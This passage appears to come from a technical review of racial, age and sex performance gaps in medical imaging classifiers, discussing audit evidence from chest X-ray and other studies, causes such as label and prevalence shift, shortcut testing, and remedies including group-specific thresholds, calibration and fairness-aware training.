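The evidence on eye images is limited and mixed. Eight of Lotfinia and colleagues' models detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in retinal images. The test set included 2,334 white, 422 Black and 244 Asian patients. None of the eight models had a significant racial gap in any measure. The median critical value for AUC was 0.077. In *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023) studied 37,399 eye photographs from a US glaucoma trial with 1,636 participants. Their model missed glaucoma 2.5 percentage points more often in non-Black patients than in Black patients, and 8.6 percentage points more often in non-Black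 women than in Black women. The FPRs of Black and non-Black patients were similar.

Glaucoma was more common in the Black patients' photographs, at 8.7% compared with 5.5%. A model that learns these rates may give Black patients higher scores and so miss fewer of their cases, but it should also give them more false positives. Lin and colleagues found that the FPR was highest in Black patients aged 60 or over, which fits this explanation for older patients.

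Lotfinia and colleagues recalculated results from a study by Vaidya and colleagues, which tested pathology models that classify tumors from images of tissue. Sensitivity differed among three racial groups by 5.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the task, and three of the six gaps were significant. The largest gap was for a mutation in brain tumors, where the smallest group had 15 cases and chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points. The 17.5-point gap for one type of breast cancer is better evidence of a real difference, because the smallest group had 55 cases and chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points.

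### Where the AUC itself differs

Lotfinia and colleagues collected 34 gaps in AUC from published studies. Only six were between racial groups, all in chest X-rays, for "no finding" or pleural effusion. All six were 0.02 or less, and none was significant. Most of the other 28 come from a single study of pancreatic cancer that compared age and sex groups. The collection therefore provides little evidence about racial gaps in AUC for other findings or types of image.

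Racial differences in AUC may be larger for models that predict future disease. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (2025) describes a model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from several years of mammograms. Its AUC was 0.80 for white women (95% interval 0.78 to 0.82), 0.77 for East Asian women (0.75 to 0.79), 0.75 for South Asian women (0.71 to 0.79) and 0.77 for Indigenous women (0.71 to 0.83). The paper reports no significant difference between white women and any other group. But judging by the rounded intervals, the gaps for East Asian and South Asian women are each about two standard errors, which is borderline and worth testing in a larger study.

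The strongest evidence of AUC gaps within hospitals is for age. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant average AUC gap between age groups within a hospital in 64 of 117 chest X-ray models. The gap between insurance groups was significant in 59 models, but in none when the researchers compared patients in the same age band, because patients on Medicare are much older than the others. Sex gaps in AUC were significant only in a Spanish hospital, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of the eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUCs were 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

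Lotfinia and colleagues' test can detect differences in ranking when groups are large. Their chest X-ray test data include at least 4,997 patients in each age band, compared with 552 Hispanic and 1,407 Asian patients. In the smaller racial groups, the test could have missed an AUC gap as large as some of the age gaps.

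## Whether a gap comes from the patients, the images or the labels

Researchers who audit chest X-ray classifiers agree that false positive rates at a single threshold differ between racial groups, but they disagree about the cause, which determines the right remedy. One group's patients may be younger or have different diseases, technicians may X-ray them differently, their labels may be wrong more often, or the model may use race itself.

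### The objection to the underdiagnosis claim

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their models underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients, because the FPR for "no finding" was higher in those groups. Bernhardt and colleagues responded in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, that the experiment could not support this conclusion. They list three ways groups in these datasets may differ.

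- Population shift is a difference in who the patients are, such as their age.
- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is.
- Annotation shift is a difference in how doctors label the same disease. If they underdiagnose one group, an image that would count as diseased in another group gets the label "no finding".

Under population and prevalence shift, a given pattern on an X-ray still means the same disease in every group. The TPR and FPR rise or fall together, as they did in the 2021 study. Developers can correct the gap by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting the threshold. Under annotation shift, the labels are inconsistent. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling the images is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. A higher FPR alone does not show which kind of shift is responsible.

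Their other objection is that the 2021 study split each dataset at random, so the test labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Suppose two groups each have 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. Radiologists recognize every sick patient in group A but miss 100 of the 500 in group B, who therefore get the label "no finding". A fair model calls 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy patients healthy in both groups. A copying model, which has learned the radiologists' mistakes, does the same except that it calls all 100 missed patients healthy.

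| | Group A, either model | Group B, fair model | Group B, copying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy (true rate) | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Measured FPR of "no finding" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy patients called healthy (true rate) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Measured TPR of "no finding" | 90% | 78% | 92% |

The fair model seems to have a 12-point gap in TPR because the test counts the model as wrong each time it recognizes a sick patient whom the radiologists missed. The copying model seems to work about equally well in both groups, but it misses 16 more of every 100 sick patients in group B than in the other group.

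Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the measured gap can be interpreted as underdiagnosis only if the test labels are correct. The training labels come from the same source, so they would then be correct too, and the model would have no labeling bias to learn. This is a good reason not to treat the 2021 gaps as proof that the models learned doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair, and the models could still underdiagnose for other reasons, since a model with perfect labels can do badly on a group with few training images.

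The example also does not reproduce the 2021 pattern, in which Black patients had a higher FPR and a higher TPR for "no finding", because a fair model tested on group B's labels has a lower TPR. The 2021 pattern would appear if the model were more likely to classify any group B patient as healthy, including those whose disease the radiologists had reported. It would also appear if group B were younger or had diseases that are harder to see, so the error rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

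*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), a letter in the same issue, also objected to the study. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in one reply. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in The Pathologist, the group agreed with several points about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must deal with these biases before using such models in clinics.

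### Balancing the test set

Glocker and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from the make-up of the test set. They resampled the test set with replacement so that the white, Asian and Black groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease prevalence.

Suppose a classifier calls 40% of sick patients under 40 healthy, and 15% of older ones, regardless of race. If 10% of group A's sick patients and 30% of group B's are under 40, the FPRs for "no finding" are 17.5% and 22.5%. To match group A's age mix, the auditor draws group B's sick patients under 40 a third as often as before and its older ones about 1.3 times as often. Group B's FPR then falls to 17.5%, which closes the gap without any change to the classifier.

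The table gives the results for white and Black patients, in that order.

| Label and dataset | Test set | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | Original | 75%, 80% | 19%, 25% | 0.85, 0.85 |
| | Balanced | 74%, 77% | 20%, 21% | 0.84, 0.86 |
| "No finding", CheXpert | Original | 79%, 84% | 20%, 23% | 0.87, 0.88 |
| | Balanced | 80%, 81% | 20%, 20% | 0.87, 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 84%, 79% | 22%, 15% | 0.89, 0.91 |
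| | Balanced | 85%, 80% | 22%, 16% | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Original | 77%, 71% | 21%, 16% | 0.86, 0.86 |
| | Balanced | 78%, 72% | 21%, 18% | 0.87, 0.85 |

Balancing reduced the FPR gap for "no finding" from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR and from 3 points to zero in CheXpert. It hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, which went from 7 points to 6.

Equalizing the prevalence of the "no finding" label cannot explain the first result, because a group's FPR at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on prevalence. Age probably explains part of it, and the mix of diseases among the sick may too. In MIMIC-CXR, about 38% of white patients' scans with disease show an effusion, compared with about 26% of Black patients'. Effusions are relatively easy for these models to detect, so a classifier is likely to miss a larger share of the sick patients in a group with fewer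 effusions. Glocker and colleagues also seem to have reset the threshold on the balanced set, since the three groups' FPRs there average 0.20. Resetting it would have changed the rates slightly.

Glocker and colleagues also tested the Stanford and Boston models on patients from the other hospital. On the Boston patients, both models had a false positive rate for "no finding" of 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients. They take this as a sign that the test patients, rather than the models, cause most of the gap. However, software assigned the labels in both datasets, so both models may have learned the same bias from them, which weakens this evidence.

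Resampling can balance only what the hospital recorded, so a difference in disease severity would remain. It also copies wrong labels along with the images, and Glocker and colleagues say that only careful relabeling can correct the labels.

Balancing the test set by resampling does not add patients. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 562 Asian patients. The interval for their "no finding" TPR was 71% to 77% in the original set and 73% to 74% in the balanced one. The second interval is too narrow because the calculation counts repeated copies of a scan as independent data. To compute the interval, an auditor should redraw patients from the original test set and repeat the balancing each time.

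Finally, no hospital has a patient population like the balanced set. The Boston classifier would still have classified 25% of the hospital's sick Black patients as healthy, whatever the reason.

For pleural effusion, Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse for Black patients. The CheXpert results give this some support, with a balanced Youden index of 0.54 for Black patients, 0.57 for white patients and 0.59 for Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR the index was 0.64 for Black patients, slightly higher than for the other two groups, so the gap there seems to come from the operating point.

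The difference was larger for one foundation model, a network that developers pretrain on a large collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They trained three disease classifiers on its output and tested them on the balanced CheXpert set. For pleural effusion, the Youden index for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below each classifier's average across groups. All three classifiers were also less accurate overall than an ordinary network trained on CheXpert alone. Balancing had already removed differences in age and prevalence, so the remaining gap has to come from something else, such as the images, the labels or the model.

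### View and exposure

Technicians usually take a chest X-ray with the patient standing and the beam entering from the back (the posteroanterior, or PA, view). If the patient is too ill to stand, they often bring a portable machine to the bed and take an anteroposterior (AP) view, with the beam entering from the front. The heart looks larger on an AP image because it is farther from the detector.

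*Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) found that a model's errors were more strongly associated with the direction of the X-ray beam than with the result of the patient's COVID test, and that the model made more errors on AP (front-to-back) images. The share of X-rays that are AP differs somewhat between racial groups. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), AP images made up 75.9% of the X-rays of white patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients.

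These differences are too small to produce a large gap alone. Suppose a classifier's FPR is 25% on AP images and 10% on PA images, and patients without the finding have the same mix of views as everyone else. The FPR is then 21.4% for white patients and 20.3% for Black patients, a gap of about one point. For the difference in views to produce the 6-point gap for effusion, the FPRs on AP and PA images would have to differ by about 86 points. Most of the FPR gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found also remained after they matched patients by age, hospital and view.

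*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that technical settings such as the view contribute heavily to a model's ability to recognize race. It also cites earlier work in which a model could identify race from an image's grayscale histogram, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. Exposure and image processing affect that histogram, so differences in how hospitals take images could help a model tell racial groups apart.

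According to the title of Lotter's paper, "mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias". One way to mitigate the effect of view is to set a threshold for each view instead of each race. In the example above, thresholds that give an FPR of 20% on each view would also give every racial group an FPR of 20%, and the hospital would not need to know anyone's race. *CARE-X* (2026), a system that reads chest X-rays, already uses separate AP and PA thresholds for an enlarged heart and a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), although its developers did this for diagnostic reasons, not to reduce racial gaps. View-specific thresholds cannot remove a racial gap among patients X-rayed in the same view.

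### Errors in labels from reports

Mistakes by the software that reads radiology reports can create a gap even if its error rates are the same for every group. Suppose that 27% of white patients and 16% of Black patients have an effusion, as the labels in MIMIC-CXR indicate. The software misses 5% of the effusions and wrongly reports one in 3% of the patients without one. The classifier's true TPR is 85% and its true FPR is 20% in both groups.

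| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images labeled positive that show no effusion | 8% | 14% |
| Measured TPR | 80% | 76% |
| Measured FPR | 21.2% | 20.6% |

The classifier seems to miss more effusions in Black patients only because a larger share of their positive labels is wrong. Effusion is rarer in this group, so false positive labels given at the same rate make up more of its positives. Balancing the groups by labeled prevalence would not help, because the auditor would still draw from the same positives, including the mislabeled ones.

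The 4-point TPR gap in the example is close to the 5-point gap that remained in MIMIC-CXR after balancing. But the example's FPR gap is less than a point, compared with 6 points in the real data, so this kind of labeling error cannot explain the whole pattern. The example also assumes that the software's errors don't depend on how the image looks. If the software mislabels mainly faint or ambiguous effusions, the effect could be larger or smaller.

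Unequal label errors can also hide a gap. If the software were perfect for Black patients in the example and the classifier's true TPR for them were only 80%, the measured TPR would be 80% in both groups, even though the classifier missed 5 more of every 100 effusions in Black patients. Adding more test images would not reveal this gap, but it might show up if radiologists read a random sample of images from each group without seeing the reports or the patients' race.

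### What a model's ability to recognize race proves

Gichoya and colleagues investigated how their models recognized race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the models that used images. Removing bone density information made little difference, and one ninth of an image usually gave almost the same result as the whole. The models also worked when all the images came from one machine or one hospital location, so differences in equipment cannot be the only explanation.

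These findings raised the concern that disease classifiers use race as a shortcut, a pattern that helps a model match the training labels but isn't a sign of the disease. Gichoya and colleagues supported this concern by freezing a trained disease classifier, replacing its last layer and training only the new layer to predict race. The new layer could predict race, so the classifier's internal features contained information about it.

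Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on networks that could not have learned about race from medical images.

| Frozen network | AUC for recognizing white, Asian and Black patients in CheXpert |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
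| Random weights | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 |

A network trained on photographs of animals and objects recognized race as well as the disease classifier did, but only because the new layer learned how to combine its features for that purpose. Glocker and colleagues compare this to sorting objects by color or by shape using the same two measurements. A classifier that combines the measurements to tell orange from blue may ignore shape completely, even though they could also be used to tell crosses from circles. A model that uses race must therefore pass the test, but passing does not prove that it uses race.

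### Testing whether a model uses race

Shortcut testing changes how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and measures whether its fairness changes too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) adds a second output to a disease classifier that predicts the characteristic during training. A setting controls how much this output influences the shared part of the network. A positive value makes the network encode the characteristic more strongly, and a negative value pushes it to discard the information. Brown and colleagues trained five models at each of 25 values and calculated the correlation between how strongly the models encoded the characteristic and the size of the gap.

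The first check of the method used age and pleural effusion. Removing some patients from the training data made those with effusion 11 years older, on average, than those without. Among models trained on this data, those that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation magnitude 0.67). When the ages were balanced, there was no significant correlation.

Among models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert, those that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients (correlation 0.47, p < 0.001). Some models that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is direct evidence of a racial shortcut for one finding in one dataset. A skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not consistently change that gap, so a model can be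 unfair for reasons other than a shortcut.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied many findings and came to a different conclusion in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used frozen models that turn each MIMIC-CXR image into a list of numbers. They estimated how much of each number race could predict with a linear regression, subtracted that part, and trained a new classifier on what was left. If a classifier trained on the original numbers relied on race, the new one should have a lower AUC.

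| Characteristic | AUC for recognizing it | Average drop in AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models recognized race better than heart failure, but removing heart failure reduced their accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did. Removing race reduced the average gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in the findings and labels between groups, and partly to chance in the smaller groups, rather than to a simple use of race. Each group's AUC, averaged over the findings, was between 0.752 and 0.767, so the models did not do much worse overall on any group.

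The test removes only what a linear formula can predict, and a more flexible model could still recognize race afterward with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also left the networks themselves unchanged, whereas developers often retrain them.

AUC is also poor at detecting this kind of bias. In the normal-score example, a shift in group B's scores made the classifier miss ten more sick patients per 100 but changed the pooled AUC by only 0.002, about the size of the drop that Kim and colleagues found for race. A model could therefore use race enough to change its error rates substantially without failing their test.

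One of Glocker and colleagues' experiments suggests that this can happen. They trained a model to predict race and sex as well as disease, so that it had to learn race. In MIMIC-CXR, its AUC for effusion was the same as before in every racial group, but the FPR gap between white and Black patients grew from 7 points (22% vs 15%) to 12 (23% vs 11%). Glocker and colleagues took the unchanged AUC as a sign that race is not informative about disease. However, the gap would widen in this way if the model had given Black patients lower scores because effusion is less common among them. This explanation is uncertain, because the gap grew by only a point in CheXpert and random variation between training runs could have contributed to the changes.

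Comparisons between models also give conflicting results. MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. In Kim and colleagues' data, one of the two models that relied most on race had the smallest racial gap in AUC (0.056), and the one that relied on it least had one of the largest (0.083). Sutariya and Petersen found that covering everything except the lungs lowered a classifier's AUC for recognizing race in CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average racial gap in AUC for diagnosis stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for recognizing race less, to 0.59, but narrowed the diagnostic gap more, to 0.07. How well a model encodes race therefore doesn't reliably predict how unequally it performs.

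### Choosing what to hold constant

If patients differ between groups, even the best possible model may have unequal error rates, as the example of equal risk and unequal errors showed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl and colleagues, shows that whether an auditor should expect this depends on how the groups differ. They assume that the model should predict each group's outcomes as accurately as possible and that the data represent the population without error.

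| How the groups differ | Example | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different images, but the same image means the same risk in every group (covariate shift) | One group is older, and age shows on the X-ray | The features of the image |
| Different prevalence, but disease and health look the same in every group (label shift) | Effusion is rarer in one group | The label |
| Different appearance of the same disease (presentation shift) | One group has X-rays at a later stage | Neither alone |

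Comparing TPRs and FPRs holds the label constant, so it is reliable only under label shift and only for a model that does not take race as an input. Chest X-rays probably don't satisfy label shift exactly. If a model can recognize race from an image, images of sick patients must differ between groups in some way, even if the difference has nothing to do with disease.

As a remedy, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation. The auditor chooses a variable, such as age, and weights the whole population so that the variable's distribution matches that of one group. Each patient's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with that value belongs to the group. For example, if 40% of patients under 40 and 20% of older patients are Black, each younger patient counts twice as much as each older one. The auditor then subtracts the weighted population's result from the group's actual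 result. A difference of zero means that the variable explains the gap. This resembles Glocker and colleagues' resampling, but it uses weights instead of repeated copies.

In US Census Bureau survey data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the racial gap in how well a model predicted income above $50,000. They explained less of the gap for a model that predicted enrollment in public health insurance, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to enrollment differently in different racial groups.

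A gap that disappears after such a control can still be a defect. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on very few patients under 40, and it does badly on patients that age whatever their race. If Black patients are younger on average, the classifier will make more errors on them, and controlling for age will remove the gap. More training images of young patients would have reduced those errors, but a reader who saw only the controlled result could miss the problem. Pfohl and colleagues warn of this and recommend reporting the ordinary comparison alongside the controlled one. Controlling for the model's own score has a similar weakness, because it tests only whether patients with the same score have the same risk in every group, which can be true of a poor model.

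What to control for also depends on facts outside the dataset. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of examples in which the data look the same but the right response differs. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age. But a skin cancer dataset may show different rates of disease by race because some patients have less access to a dermatologist, and a model that learned those rates would be wrong wherever access was more equal.

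The lower rate of effusion among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR could come from the patients themselves or from how doctors decided when to X-ray them. If Black patients in Boston had fewer effusions because they were younger, a model that gave them lower scores on that basis might estimate their risk correctly. If they had fewer because doctors there X-rayed them earlier in their illness, the same model would underestimate their risk at a hospital where doctors order X-rays later. The counts of scans and labels are the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to ask the hospital when and why its doctors order X-rays.

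## Separate thresholds, other remedies and the objections to them

A group-specific threshold is a cut-off that a hospital sets separately for each patient group, without changing the classifier. In the normal-score example, where group B's scores are all 0.3 lower than group A's, the hospital would keep group A's threshold at 0.79 and lower group B's to 0.49. Both groups would then have a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 22%. But groups often differ by more than a constant shift. The method also makes race part of a medical decision, which many doctors oppose and a US federal rule regulates.

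### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose such thresholds for any model that gives a score. They define two goals. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR in every group, while equal opportunity requires only the same TPR. For pleural effusion, equal opportunity means that the classifier detects the same share of effusions in every group. For the "no finding" label, sick patients are the negatives, so the matching goal is an equal FPR. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compare FPRs for that label for this reason.

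A hospital can reach equal opportunity with one fixed threshold per group if the ROC curves have no jumps, because each group's curve then passes through every TPR. Hardt and colleagues search for the shared TPR that minimizes the total loss from errors. Equalized odds is harder because the groups must have the same FPR as well as the same TPR, and changing a group's threshold only moves that group along its own curve. In the normal-score example this is easy because both groups have the same curve, though they reach each point on it at different thresholds. The table compares that example with the variant in which group B has milder disease and an AUC of 0.80.

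| Situation and rule | Thresholds, A and B | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores, one threshold | 0.79, 0.79 | 76%, 66% | 22%, 14% |
| Shifted scores, separate thresholds | 0.79, 0.49 | 76%, 76% | 22%, 22% |
| Milder disease in B, one threshold | 0.79, 0.79 | 76%, 66% | 22%, 22% |
| Milder disease in B, equal opportunity | 0.79, 0.49 | 76%, 76% | 22%, 31% |
| Milder disease in B, equalized odds | 1.21 with a lottery, 0.79 | 66%, 66% | 22%, 22% |

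With milder disease, group B's ROC curve is below group A's everywhere except at the two ends. No threshold can raise group B to group A's operating point, so matching the groups requires making group A's results worse. A fixed threshold cannot do this because it always gives a point on group A's own curve. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing randomly between two thresholds. In the last row, the hospital raises group A's threshold to 1.21 and then calls a random 11% of the patients below it positive. As a result, ten more of every 100 sick patients in group A go undetected, with no benefit to group B.

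If the curves cross, fixed thresholds can achieve equalized odds at the crossing point, but that point may be a poor place to operate. In the earlier example of two curves with equal areas and different shapes, the curves cross at an FPR of 26% and a TPR of 81%. A triage tool limited to an FPR of 5% would again need a lottery, this time to lower group B's TPR from 64% to group A's 44%.

Hardt and colleagues note that, at each FPR, the best TPR possible under equalized odds is that of the worst-served group. They consider this an advantage because a poor model then hurts the organization that uses it, which gives the organization a reason to collect better data on that group. That argument works for a bank, which loses money when it turns away good borrowers. If a hospital adopted the lottery, most of the harm would fall on group A's patients. Equal opportunity needs no lottery and is easier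 to defend in medicine.

### Thresholds from small groups

Suppose a hospital wants a TPR of 80% in group B and has 60 group B patients with the finding. It sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of their scores. The true TPR at that threshold has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or 5.2 percentage points, so it could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

In the normal-score example, a threshold of 0.36 gives group B a sensitivity of exactly 80%. Sensitivities from 70% to 90% correspond to thresholds from 0.68 down to −0.08, and to FPRs from 16% to 41%. The margin of error in the threshold, about 0.38, is larger than the shift of 0.3 that the hospital is trying to correct. The new threshold has about a one in 12 chance of detecting less than the 73% of group B's cases that the global threshold for the same target detects.

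The hospital can do better by setting the threshold on the patients without the finding. At 10% prevalence, a group with 60 patients who have the finding has 540 who don't. A threshold that aims for an FPR of 20% among those 540 will have a true FPR of about 17% to 23% and, in this example, a TPR of 70% to 78%. This works only if group B's scores are lower both for patients with the finding and for those without it. If they are lower only because its disease is milder, the FPRs are already equal and the method leaves the threshold unchanged.

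A hospital could also move a group's threshold only part of the way from the global threshold to the group's own estimated threshold, using the weighting that gives small groups more stable error rates. If the right thresholds typically vary between groups by about 0.3 and the estimate from 60 patients has a standard error of 0.18, the hospital would move the threshold 73% of the way.

### More groups and wrong records

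A hospital that sets a threshold for each race has no obvious reason to ignore sex and age, which audits also link to gaps. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, so a classifier with 14 findings needs 560 thresholds. Estimating a group's TPR to within 10 percentage points takes 62 patients who have the finding. If the group makes up 1% of patients and 10% of the group has the finding, the hospital needs a pool of 62,000 patients to get those 62.

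Adding groups also does more harm under equalized odds, because each added group can worsen the best error rates that all groups can share but never improve them. Some small groups will appear to have poor ROC curves by chance, and the hospital would then worsen its results for everyone else to match them. The sensible response is to set separate thresholds only where an audit has confirmed a gap, which in chest X-rays mostly means racial gaps in FPR.

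Separate thresholds also depend on records of race, which are often missing or wrong. With the rates of missing and conflicting records that Ouyang and colleagues found (19.3% and 8.0%), group B's TPR would be 73% instead of 76%, because the affected patients would get the global threshold or group A's. That is still much higher than the 66% with the global threshold alone.

The objection is stronger for individual patients. A group A patient recorded as group B would have a 31% chance of a false alarm instead of 22%. A patient whose recorded group changes between hospital stays could have the same X-ray called positive one month and negative the next.

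### Making a group worse off

Separate thresholds can also lower the TPR of the group that was better served. To correct the shift and keep the pooled FPR at 0.20, a hospital would set the thresholds at 0.84 for group A and 0.54 for group B. Group B's TPR would rise by about 9 points, but group A's would fall by 2. Lowering only group B's threshold avoids this loss but gives radiologists more false alarms to check.

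Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, prefer minimax fairness, which means making the worst-served group's results as good as possible. They note that anyone can turn such a classifier into one with equal results by worsening the other groups' results, while the reverse is much harder. Under minimax fairness, the lottery in the table would have no purpose, because it does not change group B's results. A gap between the groups would remain, and a hospital would have to explain to group B's patients why it had accepted it.

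### Calibration against equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a calibrated score generally cannot also treat sick patients alike and healthy patients alike across groups. The proof is short. In a group with prevalence *p*, let m₁ be the average score of the sick patients and m₀ that of the healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the prevalence, so

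p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, which gives p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁)

If a calibrated model gives two groups the same average score for sick patients (m₁) and the same average score for healthy patients (m₀), the groups must have the same prevalence, unless the model scores every sick patient 1 and every healthy patient 0. In MIMIC-CXR, the prevalence of effusion is 27% for white patients and 16% for Black patients. A calibrated model that gave the sick patients in both groups an average score of 0.60 would therefore give the healthy ones an average of 0.15 in white patients and 0.08 in Black patients.

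Chouldechova published a related result in 2017 for yes-or-no calls. It follows from the identity

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

With a precision of 60% and a TPR of 80% in both groups, the FPR would be 20% for white patients and 10% for Black patients. A hospital that wants positive results to be equally likely to be correct in both groups, and to detect the same share of effusions in each, must accept different FPRs.

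Not every gap involves this conflict. In the normal-score example with 10% prevalence in both groups, a patient exactly at the global threshold has an 11% chance of disease in group A and a 16% chance in group B. A single threshold leaves both the error rates and the risk at the threshold unequal, and lowering group B's threshold by 0.3 equalizes both.

Suppose there is no shift, so both groups have group A's scores, but prevalence is 27% in the first group and 16% in the second. A single threshold of 0.79 gives equal error rates, but a patient at the threshold has a 28% risk in the first group and a 17% risk in the second. If follow-up is worthwhile for a patient with a 20% risk, equal error rates would deny it to some people in the first group who would benefit and give it to some in the second who would not. This is the main argument for a single threshold on calibrated risk. Corbett-Davies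 and Goel argue for estimating risk as accurately as possible and using the same cut-off for everyone, and Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view. They add that clinical guidelines often state the risk at which doctors should treat, as for cholesterol, and that a model corrected for equalized odds will probably no longer make decisions at that risk.

One argument for equal error rates is that the risk estimates may be unreliable. Labels that software extracts from radiology reports may be wrong, and a calibrated model can still give uninformative estimates for a group with few images in the training data. Patients can also understand what an equal TPR means, which is that someone with an effusion has the same chance of detection whatever their race.

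Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which the group, the outcome and the score have the same joint distribution. In the first, the best score adds the person's group to a feature that relates to the outcome in the same way in both groups. In the second, the best score is a feature such as income, which determines the outcome directly and differs between groups. Most people would call only the first score profiling, but no test based on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two. The imaging equivalents would be a classifier that lowers Black patients' effusion scores because effusion is rarer among them, and one that gives them lower scores only because their images show fewer signs of fluid.

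For chest X-ray triage, a single threshold on calibrated risk is the better default when radiologists have checked the labels and follow-up helps patients in every group equally. Neither condition clearly holds for the public chest X-ray data, so a hospital that relies on such a model has good reason to watch the error rates too.

### Remedies that do not use race

Lotter's work on technical factors suggests using a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which needs only information already in the image file. Thresholds for each hospital or machine are similar. If a scanner adds 0.3 to every score in the normal-score example, raising the local threshold by 0.3 restores the original error rates, including the 7.7-point FPR gap between the groups.

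Lotfinia and colleagues found a much larger racial gap in FPR when they pooled two hospitals under one threshold than within either hospital. A separate threshold for each hospital could therefore remove much of the pooled gap, but not the gaps within each hospital. Per-machine thresholds did not equalize sensitivity in the Swiss mammography study, where the Philips machines still had the lowest.

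Recalibration fits a curve to a hospital's own patients so that the scores match the frequencies the hospital observes. The curve might, for example, turn every raw score of 0.6 into a risk of 0.3. A single rising curve for all patients leaves their order unchanged, so it can close a gap in error rates only by changing where the threshold falls. A separate curve for each race can also close the gap, but this is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each race. Adding 0.3 to the scores of group B, for instance, has the same effect as lowering its threshold by 0.3.

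Zhang and colleagues found little reason to use separate recalibration curves by race. Their ordinary "no finding" models overestimated the probability of a clear X-ray in MIMIC-CXR by similar amounts in every group, so one curve for everyone would correct most of the error.

Relabeling the images is worthwhile if one group's labels are worse than another's. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labeled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% described a clear X-ray. The software's error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, though it was highest in patients over 80. Better software would therefore improve the data but might not narrow the racial gap. The radiologist read only the reports, so this check could not detect disease that the original doctors had missed.

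### Training a fairer model

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives from three families, using three labels ("no finding", pneumothorax and fracture) in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

- Two simple changes to the training. One shows the model equal numbers of images from every group, and the other trains a separate model for each group.
- Four methods that aim at equalized odds. One adds a second network that tries to guess the patient's group from the score and trains the classifier to defeat it. Others penalize differences between groups in the scores of sick patients or of healthy ones.
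- Three methods that aim to help the patients with the worst results. GroupDRO, for example, gives more weight during training to whichever group has the largest errors.

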